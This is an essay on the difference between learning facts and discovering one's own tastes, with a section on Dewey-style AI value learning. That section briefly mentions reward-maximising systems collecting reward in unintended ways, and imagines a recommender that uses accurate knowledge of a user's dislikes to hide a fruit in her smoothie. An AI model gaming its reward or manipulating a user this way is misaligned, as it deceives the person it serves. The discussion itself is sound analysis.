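# Learning one's own values and learning facts: the distinction, the evidence for it, and what it means for AI value learning

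## Two kinds of learning and two meanings of "value learning"

When a person's choices change with experience, economists distinguish two things she may have learned. Factual learning is learning about the world, including what the options are like and the rules under which she chooses. For example, she might stop buying mussels after reading that the local beds carry a toxin. Preference discovery is finding out how much she values something, as when she orders mussels for the first time and can't stand the texture.

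In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) report that one of them had never eaten celeriac and believed she would dislike it. She tried it, liked it, and now eats it. Celeriac hadn't changed, and she might never have eaten it if nobody had induced her to try it. The three economists suspect that she is still missing other good vegetables for the same reason.

The distinction affects how far anyone can infer a person's interests from her choices. It also matters for artificial intelligence, where researchers want machines to learn what people value. In that field, "value learning" means something different from what economists mean by it.

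### Plott's hypothesis and the terms that came after it

Standard economic theory assumes that a person has a stable ranking of her options and chooses by it. Experiments since the 1970s have found many patterns that don't fit this assumption. For example, people reverse their choices when the wording changes, or ask far more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis as a way to keep the theory while accepting these results.

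Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes Plott's hypothesis that each person has coherent preferences, which her decisions may not reveal. In an unfamiliar task, all sorts of biases can sway her. With enough experience and enough at stake, she makes considered choices that reflect her stable underlying preferences. On this view, the odd patterns seen in the laboratory are mistakes that practice should remove. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes Plott as saying that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice".

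Plott claims both that a person's preferences exist before she finds them and that they are coherent once she has. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. The celeriac story supports the idea that a preference existed before it was found, but it gives no reason to think that all of a person's preferences, once found, would satisfy the axioms of decision theory.

According to Sugden, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected in a comment on Plott's paper that Plott assumed rationality was latent whenever it failed to show, and used psychology only to explain the failures. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, and this error shows that they use blur as a cue to distance, which helps explain why they judge distance well on a clear day. Sugden sides with Kahneman, partly because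 the anomalies in his own experiments often survived repeated, paid practice.

Plott did not sharply distinguish learning facts from learning tastes. In the passage Tufano quotes, he groups expectations, beliefs and attitudes to risk together as things people discover in the same way as "other elements of the environment". Later, in a footnote, Delaney and colleagues distinguished learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. They credited the names to the economists Braga and Starmer, who in 2005 called the first "institutional learning" and the second "value learning".

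Researchers use both terms inconsistently. "Institutional learning" first meant learning the decision environment, such as how an auction sets its price or what happens if you overbid. *Ordering effects and strategic response in discrete choice experiments* (Scheufele and Bennett, 2010) already uses it for growing familiarity with the choice context, the task and the good on offer, and by 2019 Delaney and colleagues were using it for learning about objective circumstances in general. Papers also differ on who introduced the terms, and Scheufele and Bennett trace "value learning" to Plott. Other survey researchers, including Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010) in *The first time is the hardest*, write "preference learning" instead of "value learning".

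Scheufele and Bennett expect institutional learning to make people's answers less noisy without changing their estimated preferences, and value learning to change those preferences. That is a reasonable test if "institutional" refers only to the rules of the exercise, because knowing how a questionnaire works should not change what a nature reserve is worth to anyone. The test fails if the term also covers facts about the good being valued. A mussel buyer who reads about a toxin will consistently pay less for mussels, even though her taste for them hasn't changed. A change in what people will pay therefore doesn't prove that they have learned anything about their own values.

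Scheufele and Bennett also describe strategic learning, a kind of factual learning that is easy to miss. A respondent who answers several questions may notice that the same benefit was offered earlier at a lower price, and start refusing offers that are worth the price to her. Her answers change because she understands the survey better, while her preferences stay the same.

### An expected value with two unknowns

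The mathematics uses three ideas. Utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for a particular person. Willingness to pay is the most money she would give up to get something. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. The probability of each possibility is multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and the results are rescaled so they add up to one.

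Write x for an option, s for the state of the world and t for the person's taste. If she is unsure of both s and t, the expected value of choosing x is

V(x) = Σₛ Σₜ p(s,t) · u(x,s,t)

where p(s,t) is the probability she gives to that state and that taste together, and u(x,s,t) is the utility she would get from x if both were so. Factual learning changes her probabilities for s. Preference discovery changes her probabilities for t.

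Suppose someone hands you a kind of fruit you have never eaten. There is a 1/2 probability that it is ripe and, independently, a 1/2 probability that you like this kind of fruit. A bite is good only if both are true, so only one of the four equally likely combinations gives a good bite.

You take a bite and it tastes bad. This rules out the possibility that the fruit is ripe and you like this kind of fruit. The other three possibilities now have probability 1/3 each, and you like the fruit in only one of them, so the chance that you like it has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

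Then the seller tells you whether the fruit was ripe. If it was, unripeness can't explain the bad bite, so the chance that you like this kind of fruit drops to 0. If it was unripe, the bite would have been bad whatever your taste, so it isn't evidence about your taste and the chance returns to 1/2.

Suppose a good bite is worth £1 to you and a bad one is worth nothing, and that you would pay up to the expected value of another fruit that you know is ripe.

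| What you know | Chance that you like the fruit | Most you would pay for a ripe one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 50p |
| The bite was bad | 1/3 | 33p |
| The bite was bad and the fruit was ripe | 0 | 0p |
| The bite was bad and the fruit was unripe | 1/2 | 50p |

The seller knows nothing about your taste, but his report can settle whether you like the fruit, because you need it to interpret the bad bite. This is why the formula needs the joint probability p(s,t). Before the bite, you could have assigned separate probabilities to ripeness and liking and multiplied them. That no longer works after the bite, because ripeness and liking each have probability 1/3, but the probability of both together is 0, not 1/9.

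If the fruit turned out to be unripe, your offer would go from 50p to 33p and back to 50p. Your taste would have stayed the same throughout, and each offer would have been right given what you knew. But to an onlooker, it would look as if you didn't know your own mind or your tastes came and went.

### How the two unknowns differ

In the algebra, s and t are interchangeable. We could relabel each pair (s,t) as one larger state of the world and have a single unknown. If there is a real difference between learning facts about the world and learning one's own values, it must come from something outside the formula.

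The two kinds of learning differ partly in who has authority. The seller is the authority on whether the fruit is ripe, but you are the authority on whether you enjoyed the bite. You are a much better judge of the bite you have just had than of the one you are about to have. Most of the psychological work that Delaney and colleagues collect finds that people are poor at forecasting their own enjoyment, except for experiences that are familiar and close at hand. Other people can also have evidence about your taste. Tufano notes the case of a buyer who is unsure how much she will enjoy a good and believes that her enjoyment is correlated with other people's. The market price gives her information about how much she will enjoy it, so it is sensible for her to move her bid towards that price. If she has no such reason and her stated value drifts towards the price anyway, the experimental literature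 calls this shaping.

The two unknowns also differ in how an answer can be checked. Anyone can check a fact about the fruit by cutting open another from the same crate. There is little evidence about a person's tastes except more tasting and the choices that follow, and settled choices are weaker evidence than they look. Delaney and colleagues point out that a person who stops trying new things also stops learning, so her choices will become stable whether or not she has found what she likes best. Their own experiment avoided this problem by using induced values, which an experimenter gives to objects by promising to pay a set sum for each. The experimenter then knows the right answer, but the subject is no longer learning about her own tastes.

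The deepest difference is whether the answer existed before anyone asked. The fruit was ripe or unripe before you bit it, and Plott supposes that whether you would like it was also already settled. Many psychologists hold instead that people often form a preference while being asked for it or acting on it, a view known as preference construction. If they are right about a given case, there was no earlier value of t to discover, so 1/2 was not the probability of anything.

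Kahneman took a position between these in emails to Sugden in 2015. He described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often switched from refusing to buying once they had also considered the lost cash, while people who were asked about the cash first stayed with buying. Kahneman took this to mean that they recognised the answer about cash as more truly their own. But when he showed people that their choice between medical programmes had changed depending on whether the programmes were described by lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer struck them as the real one. These informal observations are weak evidence, but they make it plausible that the question has no general answer, and that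 t is well defined for some choices and undefined for others.

### Discovering a taste, acquiring one and falling into a habit

Experience can also change the person. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) ask what happens when people keep doing something that somebody first had to push or pay them to do. They find several processes that look alike from the outside.

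Their example of preference discovery is a first bite of sushi. A person who had avoided raw fish finds it delicious, which reveals a liking that was already there. In the formula, t stays the same while her probabilities over t change. With an acquired taste, t itself changes. The coffee drinker who found coffee bitter at sixteen was right about his taste at the time. Chapman and Gneezy name several mechanisms that could change it: people grow fonder of what they encounter often, stop noticing unpleasant sensations that persist, and come to enjoy a flavour that their bodies have learned to connect with something pleasant, such as the effect of caffeine.

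Learning a fact can also look like acquiring a taste. A man may drink coffee every morning because he has learned that it wakes him up, and he already wanted to be awake. Chapman and Gneezy propose a thought experiment to tell the cases apart, in which a magic button delivers the outcome without the activity. If the man would press the button and skip the coffee, he was drinking it for the caffeine, but if he would still like a good decaf with nobody watching, he has acquired the taste.

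A habit doesn't have to involve a change of taste either. Psychologists call behaviour a habit when a cue triggers it whether or not it still serves a purpose, as when a student cycles home after class even though she is due at a dinner. Economists call an activity a habit when having done it before makes it easier or more rewarding to do again. Some of that ease comes from learning facts, such as where to park at the gym and when the pool is crowded.

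Discovering a preference is hard to distinguish from acquiring one. Chapman and Gneezy say that discovery takes a single try and acquisition takes many, but they allow an exception for skiing, which most beginners find frightening and come to love only after lessons. They count this as discovering a preference that existed all along. One could equally say that the skier acquired a new preference, and the skier's behaviour would fit either description.

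The fruit example is also a problem for the rule. Suppose you try three fruits from different crates, each ripe with probability 1/2. The first two are bad, and the chance that you like such fruit falls to 1/3 and then to 1/5. The third is delicious, and the chance jumps to 1. Your friends will think you have grown to like the fruit, but you liked it from the start and were unlucky twice. Enjoyment after repeated exposure can therefore indicate either an acquired taste or slow discovery from noisy evidence.

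The difference can still matter a lot in practice. Chapman and Gneezy end with the example of a parent who wants a child to eat better. If the child already likes some vegetable without knowing it, the parent should reward the child for trying one bite of each of many kinds. If the liking has yet to form, the parent should reward the child for eating the least hated vegetable repeatedly.

### "Value learning" in AI

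In AI research, value learning is a proposed method for building human values into an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, according to the discussion site LessWrong. This is unrelated to finding out one's own tastes. LessWrong traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011).

Dewey was arguing against a simpler plan. Engineers often represent what someone wants by a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and in reinforcement learning they train a system to collect as much of that reward as it can. Dewey's worry was that a system that maximises a particular reward may drift away from what people actually value, either because the engineers wrote down the wrong rule or because the system finds a way to collect reward that they never intended. He proposed to give the machine a pool of possible utility functions,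 with a probability for each that depends on everything the machine has observed so far. The machine then scores an action by its expected value across the whole pool:

V(a) = Σ_U P(U | history) · E[U | a, history]

Here a is an action, U is one of the candidate utility functions, and E[U | a, history] is the expected value of U if the machine takes action a, given its history. The structure is the same as in the fruit example, with U in place of t.

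The machine is now learning Ann's taste rather than its own, and for the machine, another person's values are facts. Whether Ann likes the fruit is a fact about her, like her height, and the machine updates its estimate when it sees her take a bite and grimace. If it has a ripeness sensor, it may for a while have a better estimate of Ann's taste than she does. Suppose she says she dislikes the fruit after one bad bite, but the sensor shows that piece was unripe. The machine still puts the chance that she likes the fruit at 1/2. Ann's preference discovery therefore complicates the machine's factual learning, because her words and choices reflect her current guess about her taste as well as the taste itself.

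The problem that a value may not exist yet applies equally to a machine. If Ann has no settled liking for the fruit until someone asks, there is no liking for the machine to detect, however good its sensors. And if the machine serves her the fruit every day, it may create the taste it was trying to measure. One challenge listed in LessWrong's entry is that human values are somewhat mutable and a powerful AI could affect them.

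AI value learning aims to have a machine acquire human values from data. "Acquire" can mean value inference, which is forming accurate beliefs about what people value, or value adoption, in which those values come to guide the system's own choices. When people learn about their own tastes, the two usually happen together. A woman who finds out that she loves sushi needs no further reason to order it again. But a machine that finds out that Ann loves sushi has only formed a belief about her, which does not yet guide its own choices.

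Dewey's design builds in adoption because the machine ranks its actions by its best estimate of the human utility function, so every improvement in the estimate directly affects its choices. Other systems could make the same inferences but use them differently. Suppose a grocer's recommendation program infers that Ann dislikes a certain fruit, but its objective is to sell the grocer's surplus of that fruit. The accurate inference will help it pick a smoothie in which she won't notice the taste.

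This limits one attraction of the approach. According to the LessWrong entry, value learning is unusual among AI safety proposals because it should work better as systems become more capable. That is plausible for inferring values, which is a scientific problem like any other, if there are definite values to infer. It holds for adopting values only if the system already aims at whatever the people it studies turn out to value. Without that aim, a more capable version of the grocer's program would just hide the fruit better. Present language models can describe human values fluently, but experiments are needed to show whether they also act on them.

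## Philosophical arguments on whether learning what one values is learning a fact

The formula with two unknowns treated a person's taste as something she could be unsure of, like the ripeness of the fruit. Many philosophers would resist this. You can learn that a fruit is ripe without wanting it, but finding out that you value something seems to involve wanting it. If so, either some beliefs can motivate you the way desires do, or learning what you value involves more than acquiring a belief.

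### Hume's separation of belief and desire

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Believing there is a bakery round the corner, for example, will move you only if you want bread. The philosopher David Lewis begins *Desire as belief II* (1996) with Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", and notes that Hume's "passions" include some calm ones, so the word covers desires in general.

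Later philosophers put the contrast in terms of direction of fit. According to the overview *desire and motivation* on PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, while desires function to make the world fit them. A well-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but margarine is in the basket, the shopper should replace the margarine and the detective should correct his list.

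Hume held that no belief rationally requires a desire. His view easily explains what happens when a woman discovers that she likes sushi, because she already wanted enjoyable meals and has learned that sushi is one. It has more trouble explaining what happens when someone finds out that living near her sister matters more to her than her career, because it is hard to name an older desire that this discovery merely helps her satisfy. An anti-Humean can say that believing it would be good to live near her sister rationally requires her to want to. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) describes this as one of several ways to reject Hume's view.

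Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that "A is good" can mean "A would satisfy my considered desires" rather than that A is morally or objectively good. On that reading, the anti-Humean thesis is about preference discovery, and means that a rational person's desires should match what she has found out about her own values. Some Humeans could accept this, since they can agree that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to match while denying that the beliefs motivate. An argument against the thesis would therefore be awkward for some Humeans as well as for anti-Humeans.

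### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis gave such an argument in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a simpler one in the 1996 paper. In the argument below, P stands for a person's probabilities and D for how strongly she desires something, on a scale from 0 to 1. A is some proposition, and G is the proposition that A would be good.

1. A rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes that A would be good, so D(A) = P(G).
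2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This is the invariance assumption. If D′ is her desire after learning A, then D′(A) = D(A).
3. The match between desire and belief must still hold after she learns A. By Bayesian updating, her new probability for G is P(G | A), so D′(A) = P(G | A).
4. Therefore P(G) = P(G | A). In other words, whether A is good must be independent of whether A is true.

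Someone could have probabilities like that. But a rational person would have to keep them whatever evidence she received, and some evidence destroys the independence.

Suppose A is the proposition that the village fair goes ahead. You give A probability 1/2, and you give probability 1/2 to the fair being good if it goes ahead, independently of whether it does. A friend who knows both whether it is on and whether it would be good has promised to phone you if, and only if, it is off and wouldn't have been good. The phone doesn't ring, so you learn that the fair is on or would be good, or both.

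| Possibility | Before | After the phone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The fair is on and is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The fair is on and is no good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The fair is off and would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The fair is off and would have been no good | 1/4 | 0 |

The fair is good in two of the three remaining possibilities, so P(G) is now 2/3, and you should desire the fair to degree 2/3. The fair is on in two of the possibilities and good in one of those, so P(G | A) is 1/2. Then you hear the band through the window and learn that the fair is on. That explains your friend's silence, so the silence no longer gives you any reason to think the fair is good. Your belief that it is good drops to 1/2. The thesis implies that your desire should drop with it, but invariance implies that your desire should stay at 2/3.

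The bad bite of fruit made ripeness and liking dependent in much the same way. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate Lewis's proof with evidence of that form. If you learn that A and G aren't both true, P(G) falls to 1/3 in the example, but P(G | A) falls to 0. Hájek and Pettit observe that it doesn't help to say that desire and belief need only be nearly equal, and gaps of this size explain why.

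Lewis refused to give up Bayesian updating, so he rejected the thesis. He also argued for invariance. He started by dividing a proposition into cases so specific that each includes a complete account of what is good. We then judge how good each case is by the account of goodness it includes, ignoring our own opinions. Lewis said that if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer for ever, that would be good. His own view of pain made him think this case wildly improbable, but it didn't change how good he judged the case to be.

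### Which premise to give up

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied to the first paper by proposing that your desire for the fair should match the probability that it is good given that it takes place. This replaces the equation in step 1 with a close relative. The conditional probability is 1/2 at the start, after the silence and once you hear the band, so the conflict disappears. The change seems natural, because your desire for the fair should depend on how good it would be if it happened, and the possibility that it would have been good but is off shouldn't make you want it more.

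Both versions still treat everything as either good or not good, which causes a problem separate from Lewis's argument. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine being out sailing when their friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. They are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and they find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. If degrees of desire are probabilities, the probability that saving both is good would have to be nearly 2. To keep the ratio, they would have to be less sure that saving Ann is good than that a coin will land heads. With six friends overboard, they could be no surer that saving any one of them is good than that a die will land on six.

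John Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by allowing degrees of goodness. You should desire something according to the goodness you expect from it:

D(A) = Σ g · P(the world is good to degree g | A)

You can consistently be certain that saving Ann has value 1 and that saving both has value 2. Broome gives up the idea that a desire corresponds to a single belief that something is good. He thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his formula, since they disagree only about what ultimately makes a world good. That makes the formula sound decision theory, but it doesn't settle whether learning what one values is learning a fact, because g could be a fact about you, a fact about what is good, or a number that reflects your desires.

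Bradley and Stefánsson also attack Invariance, arguing that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, Richard Jeffrey's, in which the desirability of A is usually understood as how welcome the news of A would be. Suppose a day with the fair is worth 10 more to you than a day without it. If the fair has a 1/2 chance of being on, news that it is on is worth 5 and news that it is off is worth −5. If the chance is 9/10, these values become 1 and −9. Once you are certain that the fair is on, news that it is on is worth nothing. So learning A normally changes the desirability of A. Bradley and Stefánsson add that each of Lewis's fully specific cases would have to include a verdict on whether it is good that that very case obtains, and they see no reason for an anti-Humean to believe in such self-evaluating propositions.

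You might object that a fair doesn't get worse as it becomes more certain. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the ranking of possible worlds can stay fixed while the values of D shift, because D measures distance from what you already expect. This seems right for news, but it makes D a poor measure of what people ordinarily call valuing, since you can value a friendship you are quite sure you have.

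Bradley and List show that one can keep both the equation and invariance by separating facts from values. They describe each possible world by a factual part and an evaluative part, and make the two probabilistically independent. Purely factual evidence then never changes a belief about what is good. The friend's silence isn't purely factual evidence, because it bears both on whether the fair is on and on whether it would be good. Bradley and List don't claim that the separation is always possible, and they think one should give up invariance where fact and value are correlated.

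Correlation is normal when a person is learning her own tastes, as in the fruit example. If nothing she could observe changed her beliefs about what she values, she would learn nothing about her tastes from eating.

Hájek and Pettit instead question whether G is one fixed proposition. Suppose that "the fair would be good" means roughly "I approve of the fair going ahead". The sentence then expresses different propositions depending on the speaker's state of mind, and Lewis's proof no longer applies, because it keeps G fixed while the probabilities change. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because you can find some proposition whose probability matches almost any degree of desire, but the match gives you no reason to call it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories make evaluations depend on the agent's state. For example,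 many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given what the agent believes.

This view makes it hard to explain how changing one's mind could correct a mistake. If you approve of the fair on Monday and disapprove on Tuesday, both of your reports were true, so you corrected nothing. Hájek and Pettit discuss the same difficulty between two people, and suggest that people who assume they are like-minded can take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. You could treat your own change from Monday to Tuesday the same way, but only if you think your approval can be correct or incorrect.

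Assuming invariance, Lewis refuted the claim that a desire exactly equals a single fixed belief. This is much narrower than showing that nobody can learn what she values by learning a fact.

### Paul on experiences that teach and experiences that change you

L. A. Paul argued in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even if there are facts about what you would value, you may be unable to learn them in time to use them.

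Villiger (2024) sets out the argument Paul makes in *Transformative Experience*. On Paul's account, you choose rationally by assigning a value to each possible outcome, multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for you, which you find out by imagining yourself living it. If you have never had an experience of that kind, you can't imagine it. You also can't leave out the missing value, because it might be large enough to outweigh everything you do know. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. Tasting Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, for the first time is a trivial example, and having a first child is her main serious one.

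She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. The two kinds of transformation often come together, but a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, notes that a personally transformative experience may teach you nothing new and still change your utility function. In the notation of the fruit example, your t for Vegemite is unknown, while parenthood may change your t.

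Critics have mostly attacked the claim about Vegemite and similar claims about more serious experiences. The *Transformative Experience* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several cases. Someone who brought up a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like, and someone who has tasted green and red grapes can sensibly guess how a yellow one tastes. Paul replies that a person with enough relevant experience has already had the transformation. This reply preserves her definition but implies that transformative choices are rarer than they first appear.

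Villiger reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that new experiences pose a special problem. But the finding seems to conflict with the studies that Delaney and colleagues collected, in which familiarity helped. And if people forecast their feelings badly in general, doing no worse with transformative outcomes doesn't mean they predict them well.

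Paul's own solution was to choose for the sake of discovery, so you would have the child if you wanted to find out what that life is like, however it turns out. Villiger lists the standard objections. If an unknown experience can outweigh every known value, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. The advice also doesn't help when both options are new to you.

### Does Pettigrew's reply cover both cases?

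Richard Pettigrew answers the Vegemite problem by treating your unknown utility for eating Vegemite as part of the state of the world. Each possible state specifies that utility, and you assign probabilities to the states. Pettigrew calls this the fine-graining response. Suppose three in ten people with tastes like yours love Vegemite and the rest dislike it, and that eating it would be worth 10 to you if you love it and −2 if you dislike it. The expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so if jam is worth 1, you should try the Vegemite.

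This treats your future utilities as another uncertain fact, as the formula with two unknowns did. You can have evidence about that fact without knowing what the experience is like. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), it would be reasonable to look into a mystery box because everyone who does has a good experience, even though nobody can describe it.

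Paul objects that such a choice isn't authentic, because you should assign the values yourself by imagining the outcomes. This objection has some force for a choice like marriage, but very little for a minor one like toast. Even with marriage, other people's reports can be evidence about what your own values would be, and it isn't obvious why using good evidence about yourself should make a choice less authentic.

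Sarah Moss (2018) defends Paul differently. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who can't tell which group she belongs to doesn't know that her own chance is a half. This is a good warning about careless statistics, but it is less of a problem for the calculation itself, which needs her best probabilities whether or not they count as knowledge.

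The reply works less well for personal transformation. Suppose a woman has no uncertainty. By her present preferences, a life without children is worth 6 and a life with them is worth 4. If she stays childless, her preferences will stay the same. If she has a child, she will come to value life with children at 9. Fine-graining can't help her, because she already knows both sets of preferences. She still has to decide which to act on.

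Pettigrew separately proposes, as the encyclopedia entry describes, that the woman should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, somewhat as a society might combine the preferences of its members. If we leave out the past for simplicity, her present preferences get weight w and the preferences she would go on to have get weight 1 − w. Staying childless scores 6 whatever the weights, and having a child scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. So she should have the child if w is below 0.6 and shouldn't if it is above.

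The calculation works, but neither set of preferences determines w. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, another case in the entry, would set it close to 1. He expects to inherit land and fears that wealth will destroy his socialist ideals, so he asks his wife to regard him as gone if he ever loses them. He may predict his later preferences perfectly and still refuse to count them. Paul (2022) adds that the method treats your future self like another person, and that it assumes a 9 on the later scale means the same as a 9 on the present one. Pettigrew offers a way to match the scales, but whether any such method works is an open question.

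His two proposals together cover both of Paul's cases, but only fine-graining treats your values as facts you don't yet know. When an experience would change your values, you also need a view about which values should count.

### Callard on learning to value

Paul and Pettigrew both picture a decision made at a single moment. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire new values by working at it over a long time, a process she calls aspiration. Her examples include a student who takes a music appreciation class because she doesn't yet love classical music but wants to.

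Callard says that the student takes the music class for a proleptic reason, one that stands in for a better reason she expects to have later. She keeps listening because she can see that there is something in the music she is missing. If she wanted only a good grade or a topic for dinner parties, she could get it without ever caring about the music, and if she already loved the music, she wouldn't need the class.

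Many large changes are better described as a series of small steps than as a single leap. The encyclopedia entry on transformative experience describes a relationship that goes from a smile to coffee to dinner. No single step would transform anyone, but decades later the partners share a life that neither could have imagined at the start. A person taking such steps can check her progress and turn back.

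For Callard, aspiration is a kind of learning, and the student does badly if she ends up with a superficial grasp of music. The value she is trying to understand sets the standard, because her present tastes can't. But a cult recruit could say, just as she could, that he sensed he was missing something, worked at it, and now sees what he couldn't see before. To say that the student has learned and the recruit hasn't, we need some reason to think that music is worth loving and the cult isn't, because facts about what each came to love don't distinguish them. Repeated exposure can also make people fond of things, as with coffee, so some of the student's new love may not come from understanding.

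### Felt reward as evidence

In the LessWrong essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a way to explain value learning as ordinary inference. They suggest that people treat felt reward as evidence about their own values, much as they treat what they see as evidence about the objects around them. Reward here means the good or bad feeling that comes with an experience, not the target that engineers set for a machine.

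For example, suppose a man thinks the probability that he values painting is 1/2. If he does value it, he will come home happy from a painting class with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, he will still come home happy with probability 0.4, because the company is good. He comes home happy, so his probability that he values painting rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3. Then he learns that somebody had put a stimulant in his coffee that would have made him happy in any case. His happiness is no longer evidence that he values painting, so he goes back to 1/2.

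An attractive feature of the proposal is that it makes sense of people who say a drug felt wonderful but that they don't value taking it. They would be confused if reward defined their values. But if reward is evidence of their values, they are discounting a feeling that has another explanation, as they might discount a bad bite of fruit because it was unripe.

One objection is that the reward may not be evidence of anything. You can check what you see by touching it, but you can mostly check a pleasant feeling only against other feelings. Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up of the same year, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to a fictional character, about whom there are things to know even though he doesn't exist. The comparison helps explain how people can reason about their values and disagree over them. But readers can check claims about Harry Potter against a finished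 text, and there may be no equivalent for a person's values.

Another problem is where the 0.8 and the 0.4 come from. The man can't have learned them by comparing past glows with what he really valued, because he has no independent record of that. Suppose another man has the same feelings but was raised to regard pleasure as a temptation. He will treat the glow as evidence that he doesn't value painting. Both men update correctly and reach opposite conclusions, and it is unclear what would make either of them wrong. A season of evenings with the glow may also cause the first man to start valuing painting.

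A Humean would add that "I value painting" is still only a belief about oneself. The man will go back to the class if he also wants to do what he values. Most people want that, so the point may matter little in ordinary life. But it means treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself explain how a belief comes to motivate someone.

### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that learning what you value is learning a fact could mean that your tastes are facts about you. The economist who expected to hate celeriac but didn't was wrong about herself, and someone else who does hate it isn't contradicting her. Pettigrew's fine-graining response requires only this claim, and a Humean can accept it. The claim is hard to deny for flavours, at least when you have tasted something similar before.

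A different claim is that a value is a fact about what is good, which means a person could enjoy something, want it on reflection and still be mistaken about its value. A man who finds that he loves dog fighting has learned something true about his taste, but his discovery is no evidence that dog fighting is good. Callard needs a claim of this kind to distinguish the music student from the recruit.

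Lewis took a position between these two. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he held that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him meant the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On this view there are facts about value to learn, and they are ultimately facts about us, but Lewis rejected the idea that believing such a fact guarantees a matching desire. His view also makes Paul's problem more pressing, since imaginative acquaintance is what she says a person lacks before a new kind of experience.

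One can also hold that people make their own values. Suppose a woman could become a nurse or a carpenter, and neither her enjoyment of the work nor the merits of the two jobs settles the choice. She commits to nursing, and ten years later it is what she cares about most. She had no earlier preference for nursing to discover. But she does value it now, and she can learn facts about that value, such as that she would turn down better pay to keep nursing. What psychologists call preference construction needn't involve any such commitment.

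All three claims can be true of the same person. A girl finds that she likes the sound of the cello, comes to think that the music is worth years of practice, and builds her life around playing it. Another lesson could show that she was wrong about liking the sound. Someone would need to argue with her about what makes music worth the effort to show that she was wrong about the practice. When she committed herself to the cello, there may have been no earlier answer to get wrong, though she could still regret the commitment.

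## Economic models of a person who learns her tastes by trying things

Economists who model preference discovery treat a person's tastes as facts about her that stay fixed throughout her life, but that she can learn only by consuming things. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that a sensible person would leave some of her tastes permanently undiscovered, because trying something new means giving up something she already knows she likes.

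In their model, a woman called Alice shops in every period of her life. Bread is always available, and she knows how much she likes it. A random selection of fruits is available too. For each fruit she hasn't tried, she assigns a probability to each value it might have for her. She learns its true value from one mouthful and never forgets it.

Alice learns nothing from less than a mouthful. This assumption is crucial because if she could learn from a crumb, she would give up almost nothing with each trial and would try everything. Delaney and colleagues point out that this is why people in some earlier models learn all their preferences.

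### Slot machines and mangosteens

Economists already had models of people who experiment to learn facts. In the two-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Michael Rothschild (1974), in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, applied it to a shop that doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. Testing one price costs the shop whatever it would have earned at the other, and Rothschild showed that a shop behaving optimally may settle permanently on the worse price. Kihlstrom, Mirman and Postlewaite (1984) wrote about "experimental consumption", buying something partly to find out about it. Delaney and colleagues borrow the term, but they say both models are about learning objective circumstances, and they assume that Alice already knows every objective feature of the fruit.

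The mathematics is much the same whether the unknown is a fact or a taste, as in the formula with two unknowns. But a gambler can learn about a machine by watching someone else play it, while in the model Alice can't learn whether she likes mangosteen by watching someone else eat it.

The fruits in this model also never vary in quality, whereas a slot machine pays out at random, so one pull reveals little. In *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods*, an earlier version of the theory, Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) allowed for random outcomes and found that people are more likely to misrank goods whose outcomes are random, such as a kind of fruit that is ripe only half the time.

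### Whether to take the first bite

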